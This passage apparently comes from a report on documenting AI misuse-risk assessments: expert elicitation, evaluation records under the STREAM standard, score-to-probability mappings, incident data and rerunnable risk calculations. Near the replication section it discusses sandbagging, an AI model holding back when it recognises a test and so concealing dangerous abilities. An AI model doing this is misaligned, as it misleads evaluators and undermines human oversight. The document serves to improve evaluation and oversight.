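The developer has to keep every expert's estimate and reasons from each round, because people in groups tend to conform and a dominant member can sway the rest. If a panel agrees on 60%, that figure won't show whether everyone started near 60% or whether eight people at 40% gave way to a confident ninth. In EFSA's poultry example, one of the four experts gives a middle estimate of 350 and explains it with "I guess". With equal weights, a quarter of the combined answer rests on that guess, and a reader who saw only the combined answer would not know it. EFSA says that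 organisers of real exercises should press for fuller reasons. If the answers fall into two separate groups, the guidance calls for another round or a report back to the people who built the model.

**Calibration questions**, whose true answers the organisers know or will soon know, test how far to trust an expert's ranges. For each question, the expert gives a low value with a 5% chance that the truth is below it, a middle value that the truth is equally likely to be above or below, and a high value with a 5% chance that the truth is above it. In EFSA's illustration, an expert asked what percentage of poultry consignments must undergo physical checks answers 10, 40 and 70. The truth is 50, which is inside the range. A range from 5 to 90, with a middle value of 60, would also have contained the truth but been less informative. Over many questions, about one true value in ten should fall outside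 a well-calibrated expert's range. Cooke's method gives more weight to experts whose ranges are well calibrated and narrow.

A reviewer needs the calibration questions, their answers, each expert's score, and the results of leaving out one expert or one question at a time. If the combined estimate changes a lot, a different panel or set of questions might have produced a different result. EFSA asks for at least ten questions in each subfield and says researchers still need to find out what makes a good set. A developer could find ten for invoice fraud, because banks and police keep statistics on it. For the risk that an AI model helps someone build a biological weapon, the developer would have to borrow questions from neighbouring fields, and a good score on those may be weak evidence that an expert can judge this risk.

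The rule for combining experts' answers can by itself shift the total, so the developer should choose it before seeing the answers and record when it did. EFSA suggests using an equally weighted combination as a benchmark for any other structured method.

EFSA also gives experts, on request, a written account of their contributions and how the organisers used them, and the published report must mention complaints that affect the result. Similar rules for AI would let experts object if they find that a developer misreported their answers. This may matter more in AI than in food safety because AI developers choose and often pay their own panels.

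### Names and answers kept apart

EFSA publishes the experts' names and affiliations, and their answers under labels such as "Expert 1", but not the key that links the two. Under Cooke's method, the key stays in the research group's records, where reviewers can consult it. Keeping the key unpublished lets experts disagree with their employers without having to defend a number in public, and EFSA expects them to answer more freely as a result. AI specialists have similar reasons for caution, since a developer may be their client or their next employer.

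Anonymity gives experts little protection in a small panel. EFSA tells organisers not to mention an expert's origin if only one or a few panel members share it. But its worked example has a panel of four that includes two inspectors, and Expert 2 gives the reason "I always detect small amounts." A reader with the list of names could narrow Expert 2 down to the two inspectors. An AI developer with a panel of nine would have to edit the reasons as well as remove the names, and EFSA allows light editing if the expert checks the new wording.

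When a record of expert judgements identifies experts by code instead of name, public readers can see how far the experts disagreed and why, but not whether the lowest estimates came from people with ties to the developer. A reviewer could check this with the key that matches codes to names. A standard could therefore require the developer to keep the key, along with a list of each expert's payments and other links to the company, and to show both to reviewers on request.

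### Asking for the total directly

All of this assumes that experts should estimate the parts of a risk model and that the developer should then multiply the estimates. A serious objection is that the developer might well get a more accurate answer by giving specialists access to the AI model, telling them everything it knows about the AI model's abilities, and asking how much damage the AI model will cause in a year.

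Experts' answers to narrow questions leave out whatever the developer's model leaves out. In the fraud calculation, the number of emails stays the same however profitable the fraud becomes, and companies never tighten their procedures as losses mount. Real criminals and companies would react, and an experienced investigator asked to estimate the total would probably allow for that. Experts may also agree on every narrow question but disagree about the total because they disagree with the model's structure. Their agreement on the parts then hides the main uncertainty, which is about the structure the developer chose.

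Wisakanto and colleagues argue for splitting the question because assessors can reason about specific questions more easily than about a whole scenario. Experts asked for a total may also imagine different events. If one counts scams against individuals and another doesn't, their disagreement reveals little about the risk. Some older studies of judgement found that people estimate better when they split a question into parts, but those studies didn't cover AI. Splitting the question also shows which step contributes most to the risk, which a developer needs to know to decide where to add safeguards.

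Neither side has a decisive test for AI. Fraud would be a sensible area for one, because the authorities publish losses every year. Two panels could forecast next year's figure, one directly and one through a risk model, and the organisers could compare both forecasts with the outcome. Until then, the claim that direct estimates are more accurate seems plausible where behaviour changes quickly, and weaker where the steps are stable and there is data on them.

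A direct estimate gives a reviewer much less to check than the other approach. The reviewer can still check who the experts were, what they read, what question they were asked, how well calibrated they were and how the developer combined their answers, but little else. Nobody wrote down a share of phone checks, so the reviewer can't trace it back to interviews or see how the estimate would change if the share were 50%. Recomputing the estimate only means averaging the experts' numbers. If the experts gave only brief reasons, even a new estimate from a second panel would be of little use, because there would be no way to tell where the two panels disagreed if their totals differed.

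The developer should record how finely they split a question, since this is also a judgement. In EFSA's poultry example, the assessors ask for the change in bacteria over the whole journey because they decide that conditions vary too much to model each leg. The guidance has little advice on such choices. It doesn't cover the use of experts to develop the risk model itself, and it only briefly discusses inputs that depend on each other, such as profit and the number of attacks.

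A developer can ask the same panel for both kinds of estimate. Suppose the fraud experts answer the narrow questions and then estimate the added loss at $70 million, while the calculation gives $40 million. When the developer asks why, several say they expect many newcomers to take up fraud. The scope assumption about newcomers, which seemed harmless when the estimate was 100 people, then needs a new estimate, a new entry under "effect if wrong" and a fresh approval.

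## Recording evaluation results and other data

Experts who estimate how much an AI model would help criminals usually look at its test scores first, and small choices in the testing can change those scores a lot. In April 2025 OpenAI reported that its o3 model had scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures how well an AI model solves problems in laboratory procedures. The older o1 model had the same score, which suggested that o3 was no better at this. OpenAI had used a version with one correct answer per question. SecureBio, which designed the test, recommends a harder version in which the AI model has to pick out every correct answer. On that version o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

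*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) suggests that both AI models may have reached the maximum score on the easier version. OpenAI had disclosed the format, and SecureBio published its recommendation only afterwards. But readers had no warning that the easier format could hide an improvement.

### What to record about a model evaluation

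Suppose the developer in the ransomware example based its estimate of 0.3 for getting into a network on a test in which the AI model tries to break into 40 practice networks. A reviewer could trace the estimate with a record like the following.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| AI model version | Snapshot of 2 March 2026, nine days older than the released version. Later training changed only its tone. |
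| Safeguards | Refusal training reversed, classifiers off |
| Tasks | 40 practice networks from a set of 55. The other 15 need a graphical display, which the AI model can't use. |
| Prompts and tools | Full text attached. Command line and network scanner, no web access. |
| Compute budget | Up to 2 million tokens (short pieces of text) and four hours per network |
| Elicitation effort | Two engineers for three weeks, no fine-tuning |
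| Scoring rubric | Success means copying a marked file from inside the network. No partial credit. |
| Graders | Automatic check, plus one engineer who read a fifth of the transcripts |
| Runs | Three full runs, with 24, 23 and 25 successes. The AI model broke into 30 networks at least once. |
| Excluded runs | One, after a server failed at the 31st network. It had 17 successes by then. |
| Human baseline | Six professional testers, with the same tools and time limit, broke into 28 networks on average |
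| Result | 60%, with a 95% interval of 45% to 74% |

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, ask developers to report most of these items for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, and the reasons apply equally to hacking. If the developer tested an earlier version than the one it released, they also ask for an estimate of the difference. A developer that says only the model's tone changed could support this by running both versions on a few of the networks.

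The developer switched the safeguards off because attackers may find a way around them, and a score with them on would understate what the AI model can do. But removing safeguards can damage an AI model. McCaslin and colleagues mention an OpenAI report in which the version with safeguards outscored the version without them on two chemical and biological tests. Both versions are therefore worth testing.

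Scores also depend on how much effort the testers put in. In a hypothetical example by McCaslin and colleagues, an AI model scores 47.3% under standard conditions and 52.6% with extra software to organise its work. It scores 63.7% when the testers also give it a larger budget and keep the best of five answers. A reviewer can compare the testers' effort with what a criminal group could manage if it is recorded as "two engineers for three weeks", but not if it is recorded only as "extensive efforts".

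The choice of summary figure matters too. The developer reports the average of 60%, but a criminal can try again after a failure, so the share of networks that the AI model broke into at least once (30 networks, or 75%) may be more relevant. If the developer had counted the 15 networks it left out as failures, the average would have been 44%.

An automatic check for a copied file leaves little room for argument, but written answers need graders. A reviewer needs to know the graders' qualifications, whether they knew which answers came from the AI model, and how often they disagreed. Developers increasingly use another AI model as the grader. McCaslin and colleagues cite research showing that automated graders can recognise AI models from their own family and give them higher marks, so the developer should name the grader's version and compare a sample of its marks with those of experts.

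The three runs differ by only two successes, so luck within a run matters little here. The interval of 45% to 74% is much wider because it covers uncertainty about whether another 40 networks of the same kind would have been easier or harder. Reporting only the spread between runs would make the result look more precise than it is. Neither figure covers the possibility that better prompts would have raised the score.

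STREAM asks for the number of runs behind the reported figures, which would leave out the run that stopped at the 31st network. A fuller record would list every run the testers started, with the partial score of any run they excluded and the reason for excluding it. A server failure is a good reason, but discarding a run because the AI model kept refusing, or because the score looked odd, would have let the testers choose their result.

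Human baselines need the same care. If the professional testers had been tired or badly paid, they might have broken into only 15 networks, and the AI model would have looked better than them. This error overstates the risk, so a developer has a commercial reason to avoid it, but no such reason to correct prompts that lower the AI model's score.

### The STREAM standard and three published reports

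STREAM, which has 28 criteria, grew out of a checklist that Luca Righetti, one of its authors, had used to examine companies' reports. Three lead authors each drafted an extended version, then merged the drafts. They took comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Five people tested a near-final version on two reports to see whether their marks were similar.

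| Category | Criteria | Example of what the developer reports |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The score that would show the AI model lacks a dangerous ability |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | Who wrote the answer key, and who checked it |
| Elicitation | 3 | Prompts, tools, sampling settings and time limits |
| Performance | 3 | Average or maximum score, with an interval and the number of runs |
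| Baseline | 5 | How many experts took the test, and for how long |
| Interpretation | 5 | What evidence would have led to a higher risk rating |

A report earns one point for each criterion it satisfies, half a point for each where it contains only the stated minimum, and nothing otherwise. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it satisfies every criterion. The information must be in the report itself, even if the test's designers have published it elsewhere. Developers may leave out dangerous content if an independent body confirms that it has seen the missing details.

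STREAM grades how well a test is reported, not how good the test is, so a developer could earn full marks for a thorough description of a bad test. That description would at least let a reviewer see that the test was bad.

Reed and colleagues, who had helped to write STREAM, applied it to three reports that companies had published between April and June 2025, before the standard existed. OpenAI's report on o3 at least partly satisfied 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one biology test, but only 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 did so for at most 11 of 23 on any test, and Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro for at most 5 of 19. The researchers sent the companies draft marks and considered objections before settling the final ones.

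The companies could learn from each other. Google DeepMind gave intervals for its virology scores but no human scores, while the other two gave human scores without intervals. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores to the Gemini 2.5 Pro results, the AI model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the rest, though the experts had taken a harder version of one test. Google DeepMind had compared the AI model only with earlier Gemini models, so its readers couldn't tell that it had reached expert level.

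Reed and colleagues counted 23 criteria. Eight were fully satisfied by at least one report, and another eight were satisfied only partly. No report even partly satisfied the other seven, which included providing an example question, full details of elicitation, and the evidence that would have changed the developer's conclusion. For instance, the Claude Opus 4 report included a private test of 33 questions on biological weapons, but readers couldn't tell whether the questions tested recall of facts or the ability to plan. A single example, with the pathogen's name removed, would have helped.

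Three reports from one spring are a small sample, and companies have since released several generations of AI models. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed.

### From a test score to a probability

A developer could satisfy every STREAM criterion without explaining how 60% on the practice networks became a probability of 0.3 in the risk model. STREAM's criteria include a conclusion about the AI model's abilities and risk level, which can be a single word such as "medium". Anthropic published a threshold for each test in its report on Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI had set indicative thresholds internally. But none of the three reports explained which combination of results would have led to a higher rating.

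A test score can differ from the probability that a risk model needs. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) examines whether safety tests define a probability explicitly or treat the share of failures as one. It also looks for scores that depend on a chain of stand-ins for real harm, where the test's designers assume that each link holds. In the ransomware example, the practice networks stand in for company networks, and copying a file stands in for gaining a foothold that a criminal could use. An AI model that succeeds in 60% of the tests may do much worse against a company whose staff are watching for intruders.

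The developer should settle on a written mapping from the score to the input before it sees the score. The mapping for the chance of getting into a network might look like this, with the other inputs to the risk model unchanged.

| Share of practice networks | Low | Middle | High | Added loss at the middle value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20% | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.25 | $15 million |
| 20% to 49% | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.33 | $26.25 million |
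| 50% to 79% | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.42 | $37.5 million |
| 80% or more | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.60 | $60 million |

A score of 60% maps to the 0.3 used in the risk model, which keeps the added loss under the $50 million threshold. The table also shows that this result is fragile. At the high value of 0.42, the added loss would be $64.5 million. If better prompts had raised the score from 24 networks to 32, the AI model would have moved into the top band and failed. The mapping from scores to risk model values is an expert judgement, so the developer should keep the same records for it as for any other panel estimate.

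Besides the table, a reviewer needs an exact definition of the input that specifies who is attacking, what kind of company they are attacking, and how much time they have. The developer should also list the differences between the test and a real attack, and note whether each one raises or lowers the estimate. The test is easier than a real attack because it has no defenders, but harder because it has no web access.

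The developer tested the AI model without safeguards, so 0.3 applies to an attacker who has bypassed them. If the experts lowered their estimate because they expected the classifiers to block some requests, and the risk model also included a separate step for the classifiers, the safeguards would be counted twice. The mapping must therefore record which safeguards the experts assumed.

The developer also has to state the range in which the test is informative. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) places AI models and tests on one scale of capability and difficulty. A score rises roughly in line with capability in the middle of a test's range, but levels off near 0% if the test is too hard and near 100% if it is too easy. The paper acknowledges that a single number can't really capture an AI model's abilities, but the shape of the curve is still useful here. An AI model that breaks into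 39 of the 40 networks could be slightly or vastly better than the test requires, so the developer would need a harder test to choose between 0.4 and 0.7. Some tests level off well below 100%, and McCaslin and colleagues cite evidence that errors in the questions may be the cause.

Some tests can give strong evidence for only one conclusion. In one example McCaslin and colleagues wrote for STREAM, a score below 60% on a multiple-choice laboratory test is strong evidence that an AI model lacks expert skill, because the test is much easier than real laboratory work. A higher score is only weak evidence that the model has the skill. A mapping for such a test could reasonably give a low probability for low scores and refer the developer to other evidence for high ones.

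A developer can get a result closer to an input in the risk model by running a human uplift study, in which people attempt a task with and without the AI model. Some assumptions remain. McCaslin and colleagues interviewed people who had run such studies in biology. Participants may have days to complete a task, while a real attacker would have months, and they work with a harmless substitute because the real pathogen would be too dangerous. Researchers also have to assume that their volunteers are similar enough to terrorists, whom they can't recruit.

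Finally, the developer should state what it would expect to see if the mapping were right. Murray and colleagues argue that numerical estimates make this possible, because if a risk model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and the yearly figures don't change, the developer has a clear reason to review the model. For biological weapons, they suggest that the lack of recent attacks sets an upper limit on the risk, but this evidence comes from a period when AI models were weaker.

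### Incident records, threat intelligence and usage logs

Developers estimate inputs such as the number of criminal groups and the loss per attack from incident records, threat intelligence (reports on attackers by security firms and government agencies) and usage logs, because test scores don't measure them. For each source, a reviewer needs to know where the data came from, its date, the terms on which the developer holds it, and the rule for including or excluding items.

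| | Incident records | Threat intelligence | Usage logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance | Who reported each incident, and who compiled the list | The firm or agency, and its own source if known | The product and the system that recorded the activity |
| Licence | Whether a reviewer may receive a copy | Contract terms on passing the report on | Customer terms and privacy law |
| Date | Dates of the attack, the report and the download | Period observed and date of publication | Period covered, deletion date and any gaps |
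| Selection rule | For example, only attacks where the victim confirmed a payment | What makes a group count as active | Random sample, or only conversations a classifier flagged |
| If the developer can't share it | Public totals, and the filter it applied | The result without the source, and the value at which the decision changes | Counts by category, and a sample for reviewers to read on site |

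The rule for selecting incidents probably deserves the most attention. Murray and colleagues describe a study that drew on more than 12,000 real cyberattacks involving AI. A reviewer who saw that number in a risk model would need to know what evidence of AI use was enough to include an incident, because using a chatbot to correct the spelling in an email is very different from using it to write malware.

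Two threat intelligence reports that agree may both derive from a third. For example, if two security firms each report 60 ransomware groups but both took the figure from the same police briefing, their agreement is not further evidence for the figure. If the developer cannot find out whether two reports share a source, it should record that it treated them as one source.

When a contract forbids the developer from sharing a report, the developer can still show how much its risk estimate depends on that report. In the ransomware example, with the other inputs fixed, the estimate would cross the threshold if 72 groups attempted the attack instead of 60. A reviewer who can't read the report can then ask another expert whether 72 is plausible. If it is, the developer needs a source it can share, or has to accept the higher figure.

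Usage logs are the only one of the three that the developer alone controls. A log of flagged conversations contains only the misuse that the classifier detects, so the developer would also need a random sample of unflagged conversations to estimate how much the classifier misses. It should also list products and periods without logs, as with Anthropic's contractor platforms, so that reviewers don't mistake missing logs for an absence of misuse. A developer that deletes logs after a fixed time has to first save the counts and the sample behind any figure it used.

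### Rerunning an evaluation

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* assesses whether twelve companies promised to let reviewers repeat a test as well as read about it. The researchers gave each company's published framework a mark from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria. A mark of 10% means the company barely mentioned the subject, 25% that it gave sparse detail, and 50% that it had a structured approach with important gaps. One researcher marked each criterion first, and two others checked the marks for consistency. Wording such as "we may consider" received a lower mark than a firm commitment.

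| Company | Outsiders replicate model evaluations | Outsiders replicate tests of safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 50% | 50% |
| OpenAI | 25% | 25% |
| Amazon | 25% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, xAI | 10% | 0% |
| Cohere, G42 | 0% | 10% |
| Magic, Naver, NVIDIA | 0% | 0% |

All twelve companies scored 0% for a commitment not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings.

These scores measure what companies promised. A company might give evaluators generous access without having promised it, or fail to keep a promise it made. OpenAI's framework earned 90% for explaining how its testers would match the efforts of real attackers, yet Reed and colleagues found that the company's report on o3 lacked full details of elicitation. The assessment covers the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026.

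Even with permission and a complete record, a reviewer may get a different result, or may be unable to rerun the test because the AI model is no longer available. This is especially likely if the developer tested a version without safeguards that it never released. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that even a very detailed report may not be enough for replication when the AI model, the software around it or the test is private. A developer could keep each tested snapshot for a set period. If it also keeps the full transcripts, a reviewer can mark the answers again after the AI model is gone. This would require far more transcripts than the sample outputs that signatories of the EU Code of Practice must give the AI Office.

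AI models also choose their words partly at random, so a second run will usually differ from the first even with the same settings. In the practice networks, 22 successes instead of 24 would leave the probability at 0.3, but 31 instead of 32 would move the AI model down a band and cut the added loss by $22.5 million. The developer and reviewer should therefore run the test more times when a result falls near the edge of a band.

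Tools change as well. Web searches return new pages, the maker of an automated grader may replace it, and a software update may fix the vulnerability that the AI model used to break into a practice network. A developer can solve part of this by saving a copy of the test environment and the web pages that the AI model read.

The hardest case is an AI model that behaves differently when it is being tested. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* lists the concealment of dangerous abilities, often called sandbagging, among the features that set AI apart from older hazardous industries. Meta recognises in its framework that deception could make evaluation results less reliable, but most of the companies say little about the assumptions behind their protections against AI models that escape control. If an AI model holds back whenever it recognises a test, a reviewer who repeats the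 test will get the same low score and may take this as confirmation. The developer should enter "the AI model tried as hard in the test as it would for a criminal" in its assumption register, with the evidence for it. Usage logs could provide some of that evidence. If customers regularly get the AI model to finish tasks it failed in the test, the score is too low.

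## Recording the calculation so that it can be rerun

A reviewer can rerun a risk calculation with only files, whereas repeating a model evaluation requires the AI model, which the developer may have retired. A developer therefore has less excuse if the rerun of a calculation fails. SaferAI's methodology paper and cyber study are a useful public example because SaferAI has no product to protect, but an outsider could rerun only part of the calculation from the two papers.

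| Step | What a reviewer needs | What the two papers contain |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing scenarios | Every combination considered, and why the team dropped it | The selection principles, and summaries of the nine scenarios chosen |
| Dividing a scenario into parameters | The steps, the rule joining them, and any step fixed at 100% | General rules, and one scenario in full (ransomware against small firms) |
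| Baseline without AI | Each value with its source, and any changes by reviewers | The same scenario in full, with sources |
| Change due to AI | Test results, the link from each test to a parameter, and every expert's answers | Links and summary estimates for the same scenario, and some prompts. The team promised the experts' reasons, the remaining prompts and the code for its simulated experts. |
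| Simulation | Code, software versions, random seed, number of draws, shape of each distribution | The method and the number of draws (100,000) |

### Scenarios and the rules that join their steps

SaferAI defines a scenario by its attacker, target and type of attack. The lists in the methodology paper allow 560 combinations, and the cyber study models nine. The researchers dropped combinations that were rare, unrealistic or nearly identical to others. They also dropped those in which they expected AI to make little difference, which meant predicting the result before calculating it. A reviewer who sees only the nine scenarios can't check that prediction.

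The team then divides each attack into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics, and combines the methods with one of three rules. Suppose attackers can enter a network with a stolen password, which works 20% of the time, or through a software flaw, which works 30% of the time, and the two succeed independently. If attackers can try both, they get in 44% of the time (1 − 0.8 × 0.7). If they have to pick one, and half pick each, they get in 25% of the time. If they need both to work, they get in 6% of the time. Someone given an input table with only the 20% and the 30% can't tell which rule the team used.

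A calculation of this kind usually includes a "leak" term for unmodelled routes. In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity and say so. A 5% leak would raise the 44% estimate to about 47%, so the zero setting lowers the estimate and belongs in the assumption register.

Some steps have a fixed probability of 100%. In the ransomware scenario, these include scouting the target and preparing tools, because an attack that failed there would never start. Better scouting instead raises the probability that later steps succeed. A reviewer who saw the 100% without this explanation might think it was a mistake and lower it, which would count the same difficulty twice.

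### A baseline that an outsider can recompute

For ransomware against small firms, Murray and colleagues assume 10 criminal groups that each make 200 attacks a year, with a 6.4% chance of success and a loss of $0.8 million per success. This gives a total loss of $102 million a year. The $0.8 million is rounded from $815,000, the sum of a $165,000 ransom and $650,000 in recovery costs, so a reviewer who uses the unrounded figure gets $104 million. Because the paper shows this sum, the reviewer can trace the difference to rounding in a minute.

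The 6.4% leaves out the last step, in which the victim agrees to pay. Only about 30% of victims do, and the $165,000 already accounts for this because it is 30% of an average payment of $550,000. Anyone who multiplied by 30% again would get about $31 million. The paper prevents this error with a note beside the 6.4%. But its table of estimates with AI has separate rows for the chance of payment and the ransom, and the most likely ransom there is about $627,000, which no longer seems to include the 30%. To rerun the simulation, a reviewer would need its formula.

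The researchers also checked whether the baseline was plausible. It implies ransom income of about $2.1 million per group, or $210,000 for each of ten members before costs. They compared this income with the pay of Russian cyber professionals and the earnings of a known ransomware criminal. Developers should keep such checks with the calculation, because they can expose a baseline that is wrong by a factor of ten even when every input has a source.

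The $102 million baseline comes from multiplying best estimates. The simulation will give a different baseline because it uses the mean of each distribution, which differs from the most likely value when the distribution is lopsided. For quantities such as losses, SaferAI uses a PERT distribution, whose mean is (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6. If recovery costs ran from $0.3 million to $1.5 million and were most likely $0.65 million, the mean would be $0.73 million. A developer should label which baseline is which, or a reviewer may try to match one to the other.

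### From test scores to the effect of AI

The team links each parameter to one of two hacking tests, Cybench or BountyBench, explains each link in the ransomware scenario, and admits that some are weak. For example, neither test suits ransom negotiations, and the team chose Cybench for them because its cryptography tasks might indicate how well the criminals encrypt the data.

The modelers did not estimate the effect of AI on steps that already succeeded at least 85% of the time. This saved the experts work, but it also limits how high the risk estimate can go. In the ransomware scenario, attackers have a 90% chance of success at each of two steps, gathering the data and controlling their malware remotely. If AI made both steps certain to succeed, the risk estimate would rise by 23%. A reviewer needs a list of the parameters that a rule like this holds fixed.

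The calculation also needs a setting for how capable current AI is. The researchers ranked BountyBench's 47 tasks from easiest to hardest. The best AI system they knew of had solved five, ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41. These ranks add up to 113. The researchers added the ranks in order, starting from the easiest task, and stopped before the total passed 113. The first 14 ranks add up to 105 and the first 15 to 120, so they treated the system as able to solve tasks 1 to 14.

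The human panel had given estimates for only five tasks, and the researchers used the hardest of these that ranked within the first 14. In their text, they identify it as a task called librechat, ranked 13, but in their table they rank it 16, outside the first 14. If the table is right, their rule would lower the level to the next task on the panel's list, ranked 3, and the panel's estimate for current AI would probably fall. The full ranking contains several tasks involving the same software, so the researchers may mean different tasks in the text and the table. A reviewer with the input file could settle this immediately.

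The setting for Cybench came from another company's AI model, so "current AI" in this study combines two systems. That is reasonable for a study of cybercrime in general, but a developer deciding whether to release one AI model would need that model's scores on both tests.

### When language models stand in for experts

Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one of the nine scenarios. For the other eight, the researchers asked a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, for estimates in the roles of five cybersecurity specialists, including a "Red Team Operator", who attacks clients' systems to test them. Murray and colleagues describe averaging one answer from each role, with the model's temperature set to 1.0. Temperature controls how much the answers vary by chance.

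The developer has to save the exact version of the language model, the temperature, the date, every prompt and every raw answer, including discarded ones. The prompts include the role descriptions, which in SaferAI's case were written by an older language model. SaferAI's prompt also includes the sentence "Historically you have been overconfident" and asks for answers as of June 2025. Even small instructions like these could shift the estimates, so a reviewer should be able to remove them and rerun the calculation.

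The methodology paper includes prompts for estimating probabilities but none for estimating quantities, such as the number of attackers or the loss per attack. The simulated and human panels disagreed most on these quantities.

One answer per role is too few. If the Red Team Operator would answer 40% on one run and 60% on the next, a reviewer who sees only one answer from each role can't tell whether two roles disagree or their answers just vary between runs. A developer can easily ask each role twenty times and save all the answers, which it couldn't do with human experts. Language models are easier to document in this respect, since the developer can save every input and output.

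Saved answers also let the reviewer recompute the total after the language model's maker withdraws the model. Asking a newer language model the same questions would be re-estimation.

### What the simulation hides

SaferAI turns each expert's lowest, most likely and highest values into a distribution. A computer then draws one value for each parameter, calculates the loss, and repeats this 100,000 times. The random seed is the number that starts the sequence of draws, and anyone who uses the same seed, code and software should get the same sequence. The researchers describe the simulation without giving a seed or naming the software.

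In each round, the computer picks one expert at random and draws every parameter from that expert's distributions. Suppose one expert expects 100 attacks with a 10% chance of success, and another expects 300 attacks with a 30% chance. Drawing from one expert at a time gives 10 or 90 successes, which average 50. Choosing an expert separately for each parameter gives an average of 200 attacks with a 20% chance, or 40 successes. A reviewer who used the second method would get a result 20% lower from the same inputs, because it breaks the link between each expert's two answers.

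Other links are missing. As in the invoice fraud example, the number of attackers doesn't depend on the chance of success, which SaferAI acknowledges. Touzet and colleagues complain that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to leave out such dependencies. A developer should list the pairs of parameters it linked, how it linked them, and the plausible links it left out.

In two of the cyber study's nine scenarios, current AI appeared to reduce the risk, and only the intermediate figures can explain why. The language model's reasons included friction from unreliable tools, but Murray and colleagues also noticed that its ranges were narrower and more symmetric than the baseline ones. This can lower the mean even if the most likely value rises. For example, a baseline of 0 to 80 attacks, most likely 10, has a PERT mean of 20, while a range of 6 to 18 with AI, most likely 12, has a mean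 of 12. Someone who saw only the totals might conclude that AI had made the attacks less common.

### Five experts and a threshold

Most disputes about a calculation will involve something simpler than simulation. Suppose criminals use an AI model that imitates voices to phone finance staff while posing as their chief executive. They make 200 attempts a year, and each success costs €0.4 million. The developer's threshold is €5 million a year. Five experts estimate the success rate at 2%, 4%, 5%, 10% and 40%, and the developer has to combine their estimates.

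| Combining rule | Combined success rate | Expected loss per year | Against the €5 million threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 12.2% | €9.8 million | Over |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 7.4% | €5.9 million | Over |
| Geometric mean of the rates | 6.9% | €5.5 million | Over |
| Median | 5.0% | €4.0 million | Under |

The geometric mean of the rates is the fifth root of the five rates multiplied together. If the developer applies the same rule to the failure rates, it gets 86.4%, and the two results add up to only 93.3% instead of 100%. Taking the geometric mean of the odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) and converting the result back to a rate avoids this problem. A developer that records only "geometric mean" leaves the reviewer with two possible figures, one from the rates and one from the odds.

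The mean is the natural choice if every expert is equally likely to be right, and SaferAI's method of drawing experts at random would give the same average here. But a single expert can dominate it. The median is hard to distort, but it doesn't reflect how high the fifth expert's estimate is. It would still be 5% if that expert had said 90%. The geometric means fall in between.

SaferAI uses different rules to combine experts' estimates at different stages, and it documents them. It shows the human panel the median during discussion to limit the effect of outliers. It takes the mean of the simulated experts' answers and gives every expert equal weight in the simulation. If a developer wrote only "we aggregated the experts' estimates", a reviewer with all five answers could not tell whether the developer had passed or failed its own threshold.

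The choice of experts matters as much as the rule. Without the fifth expert, all four rules give between €3.6 million and €4.2 million, so the developer passes whichever rule it uses. The fifth expert may have misread the question, or may be the only one who has heard the AI model's imitations. The developer has to record why it kept or dropped the fifth expert's 40%, and whether it decided before seeing the total.

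### The minimum package

The developer should keep the following for every calculation that supports a release decision. The last column shows what the developer would keep in the voice fraud case, assuming it used the mean and a simulation.

| Item | What it must allow | In the voice fraud case |
|---|---|---|
| Code or spreadsheet | Running the calculation, with working formulas instead of pasted results | The script, with the combining rule written out |
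| Input table | Finding every value, its unit, and its number in the assumption register | 200 attempts, €0.4 million, five success rates |
| Software versions | Rebuilding the same environment | The programming language and each add-on package |
| Random seeds | Repeating the same draws | One seed, 100,000 draws |
| Dependence between parameters | Seeing which inputs move together | None. The loss per success stays the same if attempts rise. |
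| Intermediate results | Finding the step where two calculations part | 12.2% success rate, 24.4 successes a year |
| Sensitivity runs | Seeing which inputs could change the decision | €4.2 million without the fifth expert, at least €10.2 million without any other |
| Manual overrides | Seeing every value that a person changed by hand | Old value, new value, name, reason |
| Change log | Following the result from one version to the next | The total before and after each change |
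| Frozen version | Confirming which files supported the decision | A read-only copy, dated before the release decision |

If the code is confidential, the reviewer may have to run it on the developer's systems, but the package should be the same. In a spreadsheet, the developer also has to save the random draws themselves, because ordinary random-number formulas produce new numbers each time the sheet recalculates.

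In its sensitivity runs, SaferAI divides an increase in risk among the parameters that caused it, using a calculation that any developer could copy. When the parameters simply multiply, each one's share is the logarithm of its own increase divided by the logarithm of the total increase, with both increases expressed as factors. In the ransomware example from the first section, the number of groups rose by a factor of 1.2, attempts by 1.25 and the chance of getting into a network by 1.5, so the loss rose by a factor of 2.25. The chance of getting in accounts for half of the increase (ln 1.5 / ln 2.25), attempts for 28% and the number of groups for 22%. A reviewer with limited time should therefore begin with the evidence for the chance of getting in.

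Manual overrides are easy to lose because people often make them in meetings or emails. In the cyber study, an expert reviewed each baseline, and the researchers typically accepted the expert's suggested changes. A reviewer also checked all the simulated experts' estimates of the effect of AI for implausible ones, but the description of this check omits how many the reviewer found and what happened to them.

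The record of an override should include what the expert saw before suggesting the change, which takes almost no effort to keep. In SaferAI's small experiment with falsified estimates, the original value for one step was 50%, and the researchers showed the expert 85%. The expert said this was a little high and suggested 60%, which is closer to the original, but the false figure may still have pulled the answer upwards. If the researchers had accepted 60%, a total calculated by multiplication would have risen by a fifth, and the log would have shown the change as an expert correcting an error.

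### What counts as a match

A developer and its reviewer should agree on a tolerance for differences in the results before the rerun. Otherwise, they may disagree about whether a difference is small enough to accept.

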